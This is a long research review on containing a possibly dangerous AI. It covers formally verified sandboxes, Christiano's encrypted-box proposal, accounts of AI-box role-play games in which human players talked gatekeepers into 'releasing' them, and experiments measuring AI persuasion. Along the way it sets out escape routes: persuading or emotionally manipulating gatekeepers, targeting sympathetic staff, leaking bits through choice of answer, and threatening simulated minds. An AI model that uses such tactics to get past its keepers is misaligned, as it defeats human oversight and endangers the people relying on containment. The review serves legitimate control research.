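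The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many inputs and look for crashes. A test can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that particular test programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a model of the Linux operating system running on a RISC-V chip.

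Most Linux servers use a different type of chip, x86, which is harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering everything that one Linux process does when it runs an x86 program. The proof deals directly with the machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler that produced the code being free of bugs.

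These results matter for containment because memory errors are a common way for an attacker to take over a program. A box made from verified parts would give an AI fewer technical ways to escape. The AI that wrote the proofs wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because a separate program checks them. But a library that never crashes is only one component. A proof that the whole box is secure would have to cover the operating system and every attached device, and would still depend on a model of the hardware.

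A proof of containment would also need the right specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. It is fairly easy to specify precisely that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but nobody knows how to specify that a text will not talk the gatekeeper into anything, because there is no adequate formal model of the gatekeeper.

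### Running an AI under encryption

In his 2010 post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed running a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This was meant to close even the leaks that nobody has discovered.

In a toy version, I encrypt numbers by multiplying them by a secret key, 7, so 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. Someone who doesn't know the key can add the encrypted numbers to get 56. I then divide by 7 to get 8, the sum of the original numbers, which the other person never saw. This code is very easy to break and handles only simple arithmetic. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, the cryptographer Craig Gentry explains a much stronger scheme he found, which can handle any calculation.

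Since a program is also data, a computer can run an encrypted AI while no one can see what it is computing. In Christiano's scheme, the operators give the AI a fixed time to produce an answer and then destroy the AI. An automatic test, also run under encryption, checks whether the answer is acceptable. The operators decrypt a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and if it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

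The guarantee is that the AI's thinking has no feasibly detectable effect on the outside world. If the AI could make the processor heat up in a meaningful pattern, an observer could tell the encrypted AI apart from an encrypted harmless program, and would therefore have broken the encryption. Because the hardware handles only scrambled data, the guarantee covers heat, radiation and other physical effects without anyone having to list them, which ordinary software proofs cannot do.

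The scheme depends on keeping the secret key well away from the AI. Christiano worried that any computer using the key would leak traces of it as radiation, and that a superintelligence with enough sensor data might recover it. He suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer, or destroying the key and using a new cryptographic technique to reveal the final message. Computing on encrypted data also takes far more work than computing on ordinary data.

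The encryption relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being too hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered algorithm for quantum computers that made this assumption less secure for some lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that cryptographers often use structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make encryption more efficient. The new algorithm exploits those properties, although cryptographers had generally treated structured lattices as no easier to break than generic ones.

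The attack is nowhere near practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest settings in current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on generic lattices. But Aaronson notes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that researchers very often make such algorithms more efficient.

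The cryptographers were assessing encryption standards rather than boxes for AI, but many practical homomorphic schemes also use structured lattices. A designer could switch to generic lattices and use even more computing power. Still, AI has now weakened an assumption of the kind the box needs, and a superintelligence might weaken others. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that these weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

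#### The person who reads the answer

Even perfect encryption protects people only until they decrypt something. A brilliant argument by the AI for its own release will be just as persuasive after decryption as it would have been without a cryptographic box. Christiano therefore insisted on an automatic filter that leaves the AI too little freedom to do harm. In a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he compared the AI to a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter its owner controls.

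The filter works best for problems that have exactly one correct answer, which a computer can check. The AI can then choose only whether to give it. If there are 1,024 acceptable answers, the AI can send 10 bits of information by choosing among them. Ten bits can't convey much of an argument, but the choice could still matter if people built what the answer described. One commenter suggested letting the AI write a textbook on AI safety. Christiano thought this would give it far too powerful a channel, even if several generations of researchers rewrote the book before anyone used it.

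Christiano's more ambitious hope was to ask the AI for the code of a second AI that the filter could certify as friendly to humans. Yudkowsky objected that people who could verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly know how to build a friendly one. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. That is true in general, but it helps only if someone can first define friendliness precisely enough to prove anything about it.

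The AI might influence its keepers without sending a message. Another commenter imagined that it could create humanlike minds inside the box and torture them until someone released it. The keepers couldn't see whether this was happening, but worrying about it might make some of them want to open the box or afraid to switch the AI off. Christiano thought this kind of danger would exist even without the box.

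Someone also has to hold the key, and a commenter noted that this person might get curious and decrypt an answer the filter had rejected. The laboratory could reduce this risk by dividing the key among several people so that no one could decrypt a rejected answer alone, but it would still have to trust them not to do so together.

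## Role-play experiments with a human playing the boxed AI

However good the encryption or the proofs, a person still decides what leaves the box, and nobody has proved what that person will do. Yudkowsky's chat game tests this by having one person play the boxed AI and another play the gatekeeper. The results are evidence about whether an AI could escape through people, but not about whether designers should assume that it can.

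### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, told a mailing list about two games he had played as the AI. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky had promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in. The players agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky later said that McFadzean's game took about four hours because the AI can continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen.

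In another message to the list, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he wanted to prove wrong the people who couldn't imagine an AI persuading them against their will.

After the second game, Yudkowsky published a longer set of rules for anyone who wanted to try. The AI player can promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but he can't use real-world inducements, such as offering the person playing the gatekeeper $100 or hiring thugs to threaten him. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but he can refuse to release the AI, even for a bad reason or no reason, and he can drop out of character.

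The gatekeeper can't stall by asking for something nobody can produce. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it has provided one, and both players treat the cure as real. If he wants a week to think, a week passes in the story and the conversation resumes. Yudkowsky said he had followed the AI player's half of these rules in both of his own games, which he played before writing the rules down.

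The gatekeeper seems to have an enormous advantage, since he can win by typing "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that both sides should have a fair chance in ordinary role-playing, but that in this experiment, finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a perfectly good answer.

Yudkowsky has never released the conversations. He argued that people who read them would say they wouldn't have been convinced, and would go on believing themselves safe. His only hint about his method is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

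*Shut up and do the impossible* describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he was released in three of five games.

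### Other players' wins and losses

Justin Corwin played the largest set of games. According to LessWrong, he played the AI 26 times, and he and Yudkowsky both won many games but not all. Corwin set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him.

Tuxedage, a user of the LessWrong forum, has described his games in more detail than most. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September, he reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that another user, SoundLogic, had let him out. (His other win was as a gatekeeper.) Tuxedage had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper couldn't browse the web during the game or answer everything with "k". He worked from a script and thought emotional trickery mattered more than logic. A third user read the conversation and confirmed that the players had followed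 the rules.

When readers asked, SoundLogic said that after some thought he didn't stand by his decision. He suggested that Tuxedage had put him into a sort of phase in which he wanted to let the AI out. His change of mind makes the win a weaker argument for releasing an AI, but the win is still just as worrying, because a real gatekeeper who changed his mind a week later would be too late.

Many people then asked to play, and Tuxedage accepted the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 for a game, or $750 in total if Tuxedage won. Tuxedage reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he lost both. He had estimated his chance of winning at 90% against a user called Alexei and 85% against an anonymous gatekeeper. If those estimates were right and the games were independent, his chance of losing both was only 1.5%.

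Tuxedage made the 90% estimate before agreeing to a rule change that hurt him. Normally the AI player decides what is true in the imaginary world, but in this game Alexei did. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people would die for each day he stayed in the box, Alexei could reply that nobody dies in this world.

The anonymous gatekeeper prepared more thoroughly. He had read Tuxedage's published advice on how to play the AI, guessed that Tuxedage would be working from a script, and used some deception to disrupt it. The game still lasted five hours, and the gatekeeper thought he might well have given in if he hadn't read the advice. Both gatekeepers afterwards believed that Tuxedage would beat the average person at least 80% of the time.

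Several other AI players have failed. The blogger Garret (2008) took up the challenge after criticising Yudkowsky's secrecy, and reported that he lost but put up a good fight. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In 2022 another AI player advertised for gatekeepers while pretending to be writing a special computer program for the game. Plenty of people volunteered, but he still lost, as the title *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* indicates.

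Accounts by gatekeepers who lost are rarer. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra, who played the AI. They typed to each other from separate rooms. They played for no money, because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch and any sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra.

Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability, but gave in after about four hours. Datawitch found the experience exhausting and concluded that people's minds, including Datawitch's own, are easier to manipulate than they seem from the inside. Ra knew Datawitch well, which presumably helped, but Datawitch pointed out that an AI that had read years of someone's private chats could know them equally well.

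### How often gatekeepers give in

Yudkowsky won three of five games, a success rate of 60%, but five games are too few to estimate his true rate precisely. If his chance of winning each game had been 15%, he would still have won at least three about one time in forty. If it had been 95%, he would have won three or fewer about as rarely. The exact 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 15% to 95%.

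Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the five gatekeepers as a random sample of some larger group. Yudkowsky's policy, published in 2002, was to play only against people who wanted to use a box to contain a superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. They were good subjects for proving his point, but people who have spent their free time arguing about superintelligence may be unusually willing to take a strange argument seriously when someone else, such as a security guard, might just say no.

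The later gatekeepers were curious people with money to spare, and Yudkowsky didn't think they really believed that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them. Tuxedage noticed the same problem with his own opponents. Alexei, for example, thought before the game that an actual superhuman AI would have a 99% chance of persuading him, so he had little belief in boxing for the game to refute.

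People may also resist much harder when losing would hurt. Yudkowsky won both games when he was offering $10 or $20, but only one of the three with thousands of dollars at risk. These results barely support that explanation, however. If money made no difference and his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, they would have included both low-stakes games three times in ten.

A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than any of these players, which should make her more careful. But she might also believe she had more to gain if the AI offered to cure her child's illness and she thought it could.

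In 2002, the computer scientist Hal Finney raised a related doubt about how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were determined to keep the AI in, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they let it out. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

Nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. One reader of Datawitch's account had won easily as a gatekeeper, and wondered whether people bother to write up games that end as everyone expects. Suppose gatekeepers release the AI in 5 of every 100 games, and players report all of those games but only a fifth of the other 95. The public would hear of 5 wins for the AI and 19 losses, so the AI would seem to win 21% of the time, about four times the true rate.

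Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Researchers have since run randomized experiments on persuasion, such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They avoid many of these problems but don't test whether someone can be persuaded to release a boxed AI.

### What one release proves

Counting results matters much less for Yudkowsky's original purpose, because one genuine counterexample refutes the claim that no firmly resolved gatekeeper could be talked into releasing an AI. Russell and McFadzean both expected to hold out, and neither did. Alexei won but still drew the right lesson, that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate how likely you are to be persuaded.

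The claim still matters in practice. Another reader of Datawitch's account observed that AI companies connect their models to the internet but still rely partly on employees to read what a model writes and decide whether it is fit to release. Those employees may also think nobody could talk them into a bad decision.

However, a counterexample has to be genuine, and the secrecy makes this hard to check. Garret suggested that an AI player could pay the gatekeeper $500 to report a release. Russell Wallace, one of Yudkowsky's later gatekeepers, told another reader that his game had involved no unfair tricks. Garret then asked how anyone could know that Wallace existed.

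Fraud on this scale seems unlikely, given how many people have now reported losing. But an honest gatekeeper could have let the AI out for a reason that wouldn't apply in real life. A reader of *Shut up and do the impossible* suggested how. The AI player argues that AI is extremely dangerous, that people will underestimate the danger if they hear that a gatekeeper held out, and that the responsible thing is therefore to lose and keep quiet about why. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might find this persuasive, and losing would cost him only $10.

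This is arguably against the rules, since it brings in a real-world consideration. It would also be useless to an actual AI, whose release would be a disaster rather than a warning. Yudkowsky might reply that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether anyone broke the rules, and that persuading him to accept a cheat "shows something in itself". It shows that the gatekeeper was open to persuasion, but not that he would have unlocked a real box.

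Published conversations would help settle this. *AI box log* (2012) contains one, but the AI in it stayed in the box. In 2015, another player, pinkgothic, shared a log alongside *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. Datawitch defended secrecy, saying the conversation had been very personal and would have gone differently if they had expected to publish it. As a compromise, a reader proposed that someone both players trust read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI safety.

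### Escapes that the rules leave out

A laboratory would want to know how often a trained team would yield, but it can't learn this from the games, because the rules allow only one gatekeeper and he can't ask his friends for advice. One reader of *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* remarked that in real life he would tell the AI that its argument sounded plausible and that he wanted to sleep on it and consult some other smart people.

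Prisons may be a better guide to what a trained team can do. A reader of Datawitch's account pointed out that prisoners regularly talk to guards, who almost never let them out. Guards have colleagues, procedures and a lot to lose, and the anonymous gatekeeper's win over Tuxedage suggests that preparation also helps. But prisoners are no cleverer than their guards and can't credibly promise a cure for cancer, as a superintelligent AI might.

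In other ways the game is harder for the AI player than a real escape would be. Datawitch noted that a real gatekeeper might have to resist for eight hours a day, against something far more capable than Ra. The AI player also can't win by trickery, such as getting the gatekeeper to type "you are out" in answer to some other question. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a molecular factory, which a real AI could use to escape, still wins if he refuses to release the AI. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a judge would decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted such a gift, but he left it for others to try.

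The AI player is a person typing in an ordinary chat program, so there is no box to break out of. He wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let him go, so hacking skill gives him no advantage. Even if Yudkowsky had won all five games, the results would have been no evidence about whether a persuasive AI could hack.

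## Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades people

Randomized experiments on persuasion involve far more people than the AI-box games. Researchers randomly assign thousands of participants to talk with an AI, a human or neither, then compare what they think or do afterwards. The results show how well existing AI models change people's minds, which is relevant to whether an AI could escape by persuading people. They don't provide evidence about whether it could escape by technical means, or about what designers should assume.

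### AI against debaters and professional canvassers

The most thorough comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four experiments in which a total of 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 14 minutes with a persuader (a person or an AI model, but they weren't told which) and rated the proposal again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuader's effect is how much further people moved towards the proposal than the control group did.

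The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. The researchers tried hard to find humans who could match the models, and offered most of the groups prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Did best in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
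| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policies that everyone argued for. In the coaching sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their effect grew by only 1.0 point, which may be chance.

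The researchers found no exceptionally persuasive people hidden by the human average. In the first two experiments, their highest estimate for any single human persuader was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. People who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6p more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more.

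### Slowing the AI down

The AI also wrote much more than its opponents and replied faster. An elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers had some of the AI models write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending it. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

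The researchers think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims also persuaded more. This is a correlation, so something else about the longer messages could be responsible.

False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. A laboratory therefore shouldn't count on its gatekeepers to notice when a contained AI lies to them.

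Slowing the AI is an easy precaution, because a laboratory can limit the length and timing of messages without understanding the AI that writes them. This would remove the AI's lead over the best humans but leave most of its persuasive effect. The slowed AI made only a third as many claims and lost 4.2 of its roughly 14 points, keeping about 70% of its effect. It was still about as persuasive as an expert debater who had trained against it.

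Total output may matter as well as speed. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. If the gatekeeper always answered at once, a slowed AI could write as many in less than an hour and about 17,000 in an eight-hour shift. Slow messages give the reader more time to think of objections, but the experiment doesn't show whether a long, slow conversation persuades as well as a short, fast one, so a laboratory couldn't be sure that delay alone was enough. It would be safer to limit total output too, as designers do when they restrict an oracle to very short answers.

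A superintelligence might also need fewer claims to persuade someone. Existing models seem to persuade people by supplying more claims, but an AI that understood its reader much better could choose the few that mattered to her.

### Why an earlier review found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, into one estimate. It found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Statisticians usually call a gap of 0.2 small. But the individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average combines situations in which the true gap differs.

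Hölbling and colleagues covered older models than the experiments with debaters and canvassers, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the most recent model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The format also differed. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single fixed message, and in five of those it was under 200 words long. An AI gains little from its speed in a message that short, and a human writer has time to polish one. Most of the comparisons were therefore closer to the contest with the slowed AI, which also ended in a tie.

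The choice of human opponents doesn't explain the disagreement as easily. World champion debaters are stronger than the people in most earlier studies, which should have made the AI's lead smaller. However, the debaters had to write every message during the conversation, because the chat program blocked them from pasting in prepared text. They might have done better with a carefully written essay.

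Hölbling and colleagues found, in an analysis that considered several factors together, that AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages. This is weak support for the explanation, because they fitted five coefficients to only 12 results. The same analysis put GPT-3 models ahead of GPT-4, which suggests it may have fitted noise.

The two sets of results are compatible if the meta-analysis covers older models and mostly short messages. An AI talking with a gatekeeper would be a newer model in a live conversation, so the later experiments are the better guide.

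### From policy opinions to a gatekeeper's decision

Suppose a gatekeeper rates the idea of releasing the AI at 5 out of 100. If the AI raises her rating by the average of 13 points, she ends at 18 and still refuses.

Some participants changed their minds much more than the average. Among those who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of the people who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But nobody had trained these participants to oppose the proposal, and they faced no consequences for changing their minds.

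Changing what people think also seems to require different methods from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

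This makes the result with the slowed AI less reassuring. Restricting the AI's output seems to work by reducing the information it supplies, but information wasn't what got people to sign petitions. A short message that made a gatekeeper feel she must act at once might lose less of its effect under the restriction than a long argument would. The petition experiments didn't include a slowed AI, so this is only a guess.

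Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on action came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI seeking release would therefore do better to target a colleague who already thinks it deserves more freedom than a gatekeeper who is firmly against releasing it. A laboratory might want to know whether employees have such sympathies before giving them access that could be used to release the AI.

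Persuasion also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Like the objection from chaos theory, this is a bigger problem for an AI that needs a lasting accomplice than for one that only needs someone to release it once.

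An AI that has to hide what it is doing seems to be much less persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use chatbots. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when they could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

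A boxed AI would face a similar choice if someone read its transcripts, since arguing openly for its release would alert that person. The comparison is rough because basic income probably came up only occasionally, while a boxed AI might have its gatekeeper's attention all day.

### Acting against one's own interests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that experiments like these reveal much about dangerous persuasion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit, because people's responses are partly random. They also object that participants in the usual tests give up little or nothing. Some tests only ask people whether they believe a claim,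 and others ask them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord.

The same objection applies to the donation experiment, because the sum was at most £1 and went to a cause that many people support anyway. The AI easily outperformed trained canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which counts against the prediction if giving money away is acting against one's interests.

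*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sum, a £97 lottery prize. Before the draw, participants decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who discussed the decision with an AI model chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking with another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, even though participants rated the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

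So an AI can sound convincing without changing what people do. But the researchers had asked the model only to advise people, so this wasn't a failed attempt to change their decisions. When they asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the person it was advising and suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did.

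In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind told its model to promote a policy position, an investment or a health supplement to people in the UK, the US and India. The study had 10,101 participants, but some read information cards instead of talking with the AI. Participants could then put part of a small bonus toward their choice. The bonus was worth about $3 or less in the policy and investment tasks.

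In all three areas, the AI changed some beliefs more than the cards did, but it got significantly more people to commit money only in the investment task. That was also the task in which they could hope to profit, so committing money was hardly against their interests. This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is harder to get people to take costly action than to get them to agree.

However, people do act against their interests when an AI misleads them about what those interests are. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. For the others, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. Accuracy was 62.4% when human persuaders argued for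 wrong answers, and 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

The AI cost people more money than the human persuaders did, even though the human persuaders earned money for succeeding. This is the strongest evidence here against the prediction, but it isn't decisive, because the human persuaders were online workers rather than trained professionals. Participants still rejected the wrong answers most of the time.

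Some participants were also far easier to lead than others. Individuals gave the answer Claude steered them toward, right or wrong, on between 10% and 100% of questions. An AI that could talk to a large staff might need only one person near the top of that range to escape.

Like fraud victims, the quiz takers lost money because they thought the AI's answer would earn them money. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting more capable systems will also seem to be in people's own interest, so it is a mistake to picture such an AI as a salesman. A gatekeeper who released an AI would probably believe that she was helping her employer, her family or the AI itself. The self-interest objection holds only if she can see what harm the release would do.

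Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI may not have to outperform trained humans to escape, because human fraudsters already succeed against careless staff.

### Targets who know what to expect

The quiz takers did learn to distrust the AI. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it when it argued for a wrong answer. Participants followed its advice 72.6% of the time before they had confidently held on to a right answer against its arguments, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. A gatekeeper may therefore become harder to fool, but only after she catches the AI in a lie.

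A warning beforehand can also help if it explains what the AI is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 points when a notice only identified it as an AI, which nearly everyone realised anyway. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

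A much vaguer warning worked about as well in experiments with 3,208 Americans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that AI models can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48%. Telling them which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

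If a warning removes half of an AI's persuasive effect and slowing the AI down removes 30%, the two together would leave about 35% of the effect, assuming each works as well combined as it does alone. They may not, since both could work by giving people more opportunity to argue back.

A warning helped shoppers much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When an AI model promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. With a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% still chose one, and the small reduction could be due to chance.

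This may be because someone who asks for a book recommendation has no position to defend, and a sponsored book may suit her as well as any other. People who discuss housing policy often already hold a view, so a warning gives them a reason to keep it.

A gatekeeper might be in either situation. She knows that the AI may try to get out, so she would expect it to ask for release. But she also relies on it for useful answers. If it recommends software for the next experiment, she is more like the shopper, and a general warning may not help her notice that the recommendation serves the AI's purposes.

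When Salvi and colleagues told the shopping AI to conceal its aims, participants' average accuracy at identifying the promoted books was below 10%. Concealment also made the AI less persuasive, as it did in the eight-week experiment. Only 40.7% of people then chose a sponsored book, though this was still well above the 22.4% who did so with ordinary search.

None of these warnings amounts to training. The debaters' coaching taught them to persuade, not to resist persuasion, and the people the AI tried to influence read at most a short notice. A laboratory could do much more, such as having its gatekeepers practise against persuasive models and testing them with staged escape attempts. It would also have to keep this up for as long as the AI was contained. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, and a gatekeeper would see one every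 day.

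## Whether persuasion and hacking ability rise together across AI models

Even if a laboratory trained its gatekeepers so well that no AI could persuade them to release it, an AI that was also a good hacker might escape by hacking the computer it runs on. The earlier example used an invented figure for the correlation between persuasion and hacking ability, but we can measure that correlation by comparing real models. The comparison is evidence about whether a persuader could escape, but it doesn't settle what designers should assume.

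### Why models that do well on one test do well on others

AI models that score well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually score well on others. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Correlations were only slightly higher within a category, such as coding, than across categories (0.79 versus 0.68).

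A common factor, a single underlying quantity that affects every score, could explain this pattern. In the simplest version, a model's score on each test depends partly on the factor and partly on skills that only that test requires. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with the factor. Suppose the factor is general capability. If persuasion and hacking each had a correlation of 0.9 with it, their correlation would be 0.81, and a strong persuader would usually be a strong hacker. If persuasion's correlation with general capability were only 0.3, the correlation between persuasion and hacking would fall to 0.27.

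In two 2026 studies, a single common factor accounted for most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, put its share at 79.4% in a July 2026 analysis of 96 versions of AI models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Some of this may reflect the passage of time, because newer AI models are better at most things. Similarly, shoe size is correlated with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. When Zhu adjusted the scores for each model's release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall.

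Zhu's benchmarks include coding tests but none of persuasion, so they can't show whether persuasion depends on the same factor. It also isn't clear what the factor is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

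Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component, which it called "Claudiness". The models that scored high on it, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefits apparently didn't spread to everything else. If persuasion and hacking are also separate abilities, they will rise together only as long as developers keep improving both.

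### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The largest study of this question suggests that general capability only partly explains how persuasive a model is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. On average, a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people 1.59 points further on a 100-point scale (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

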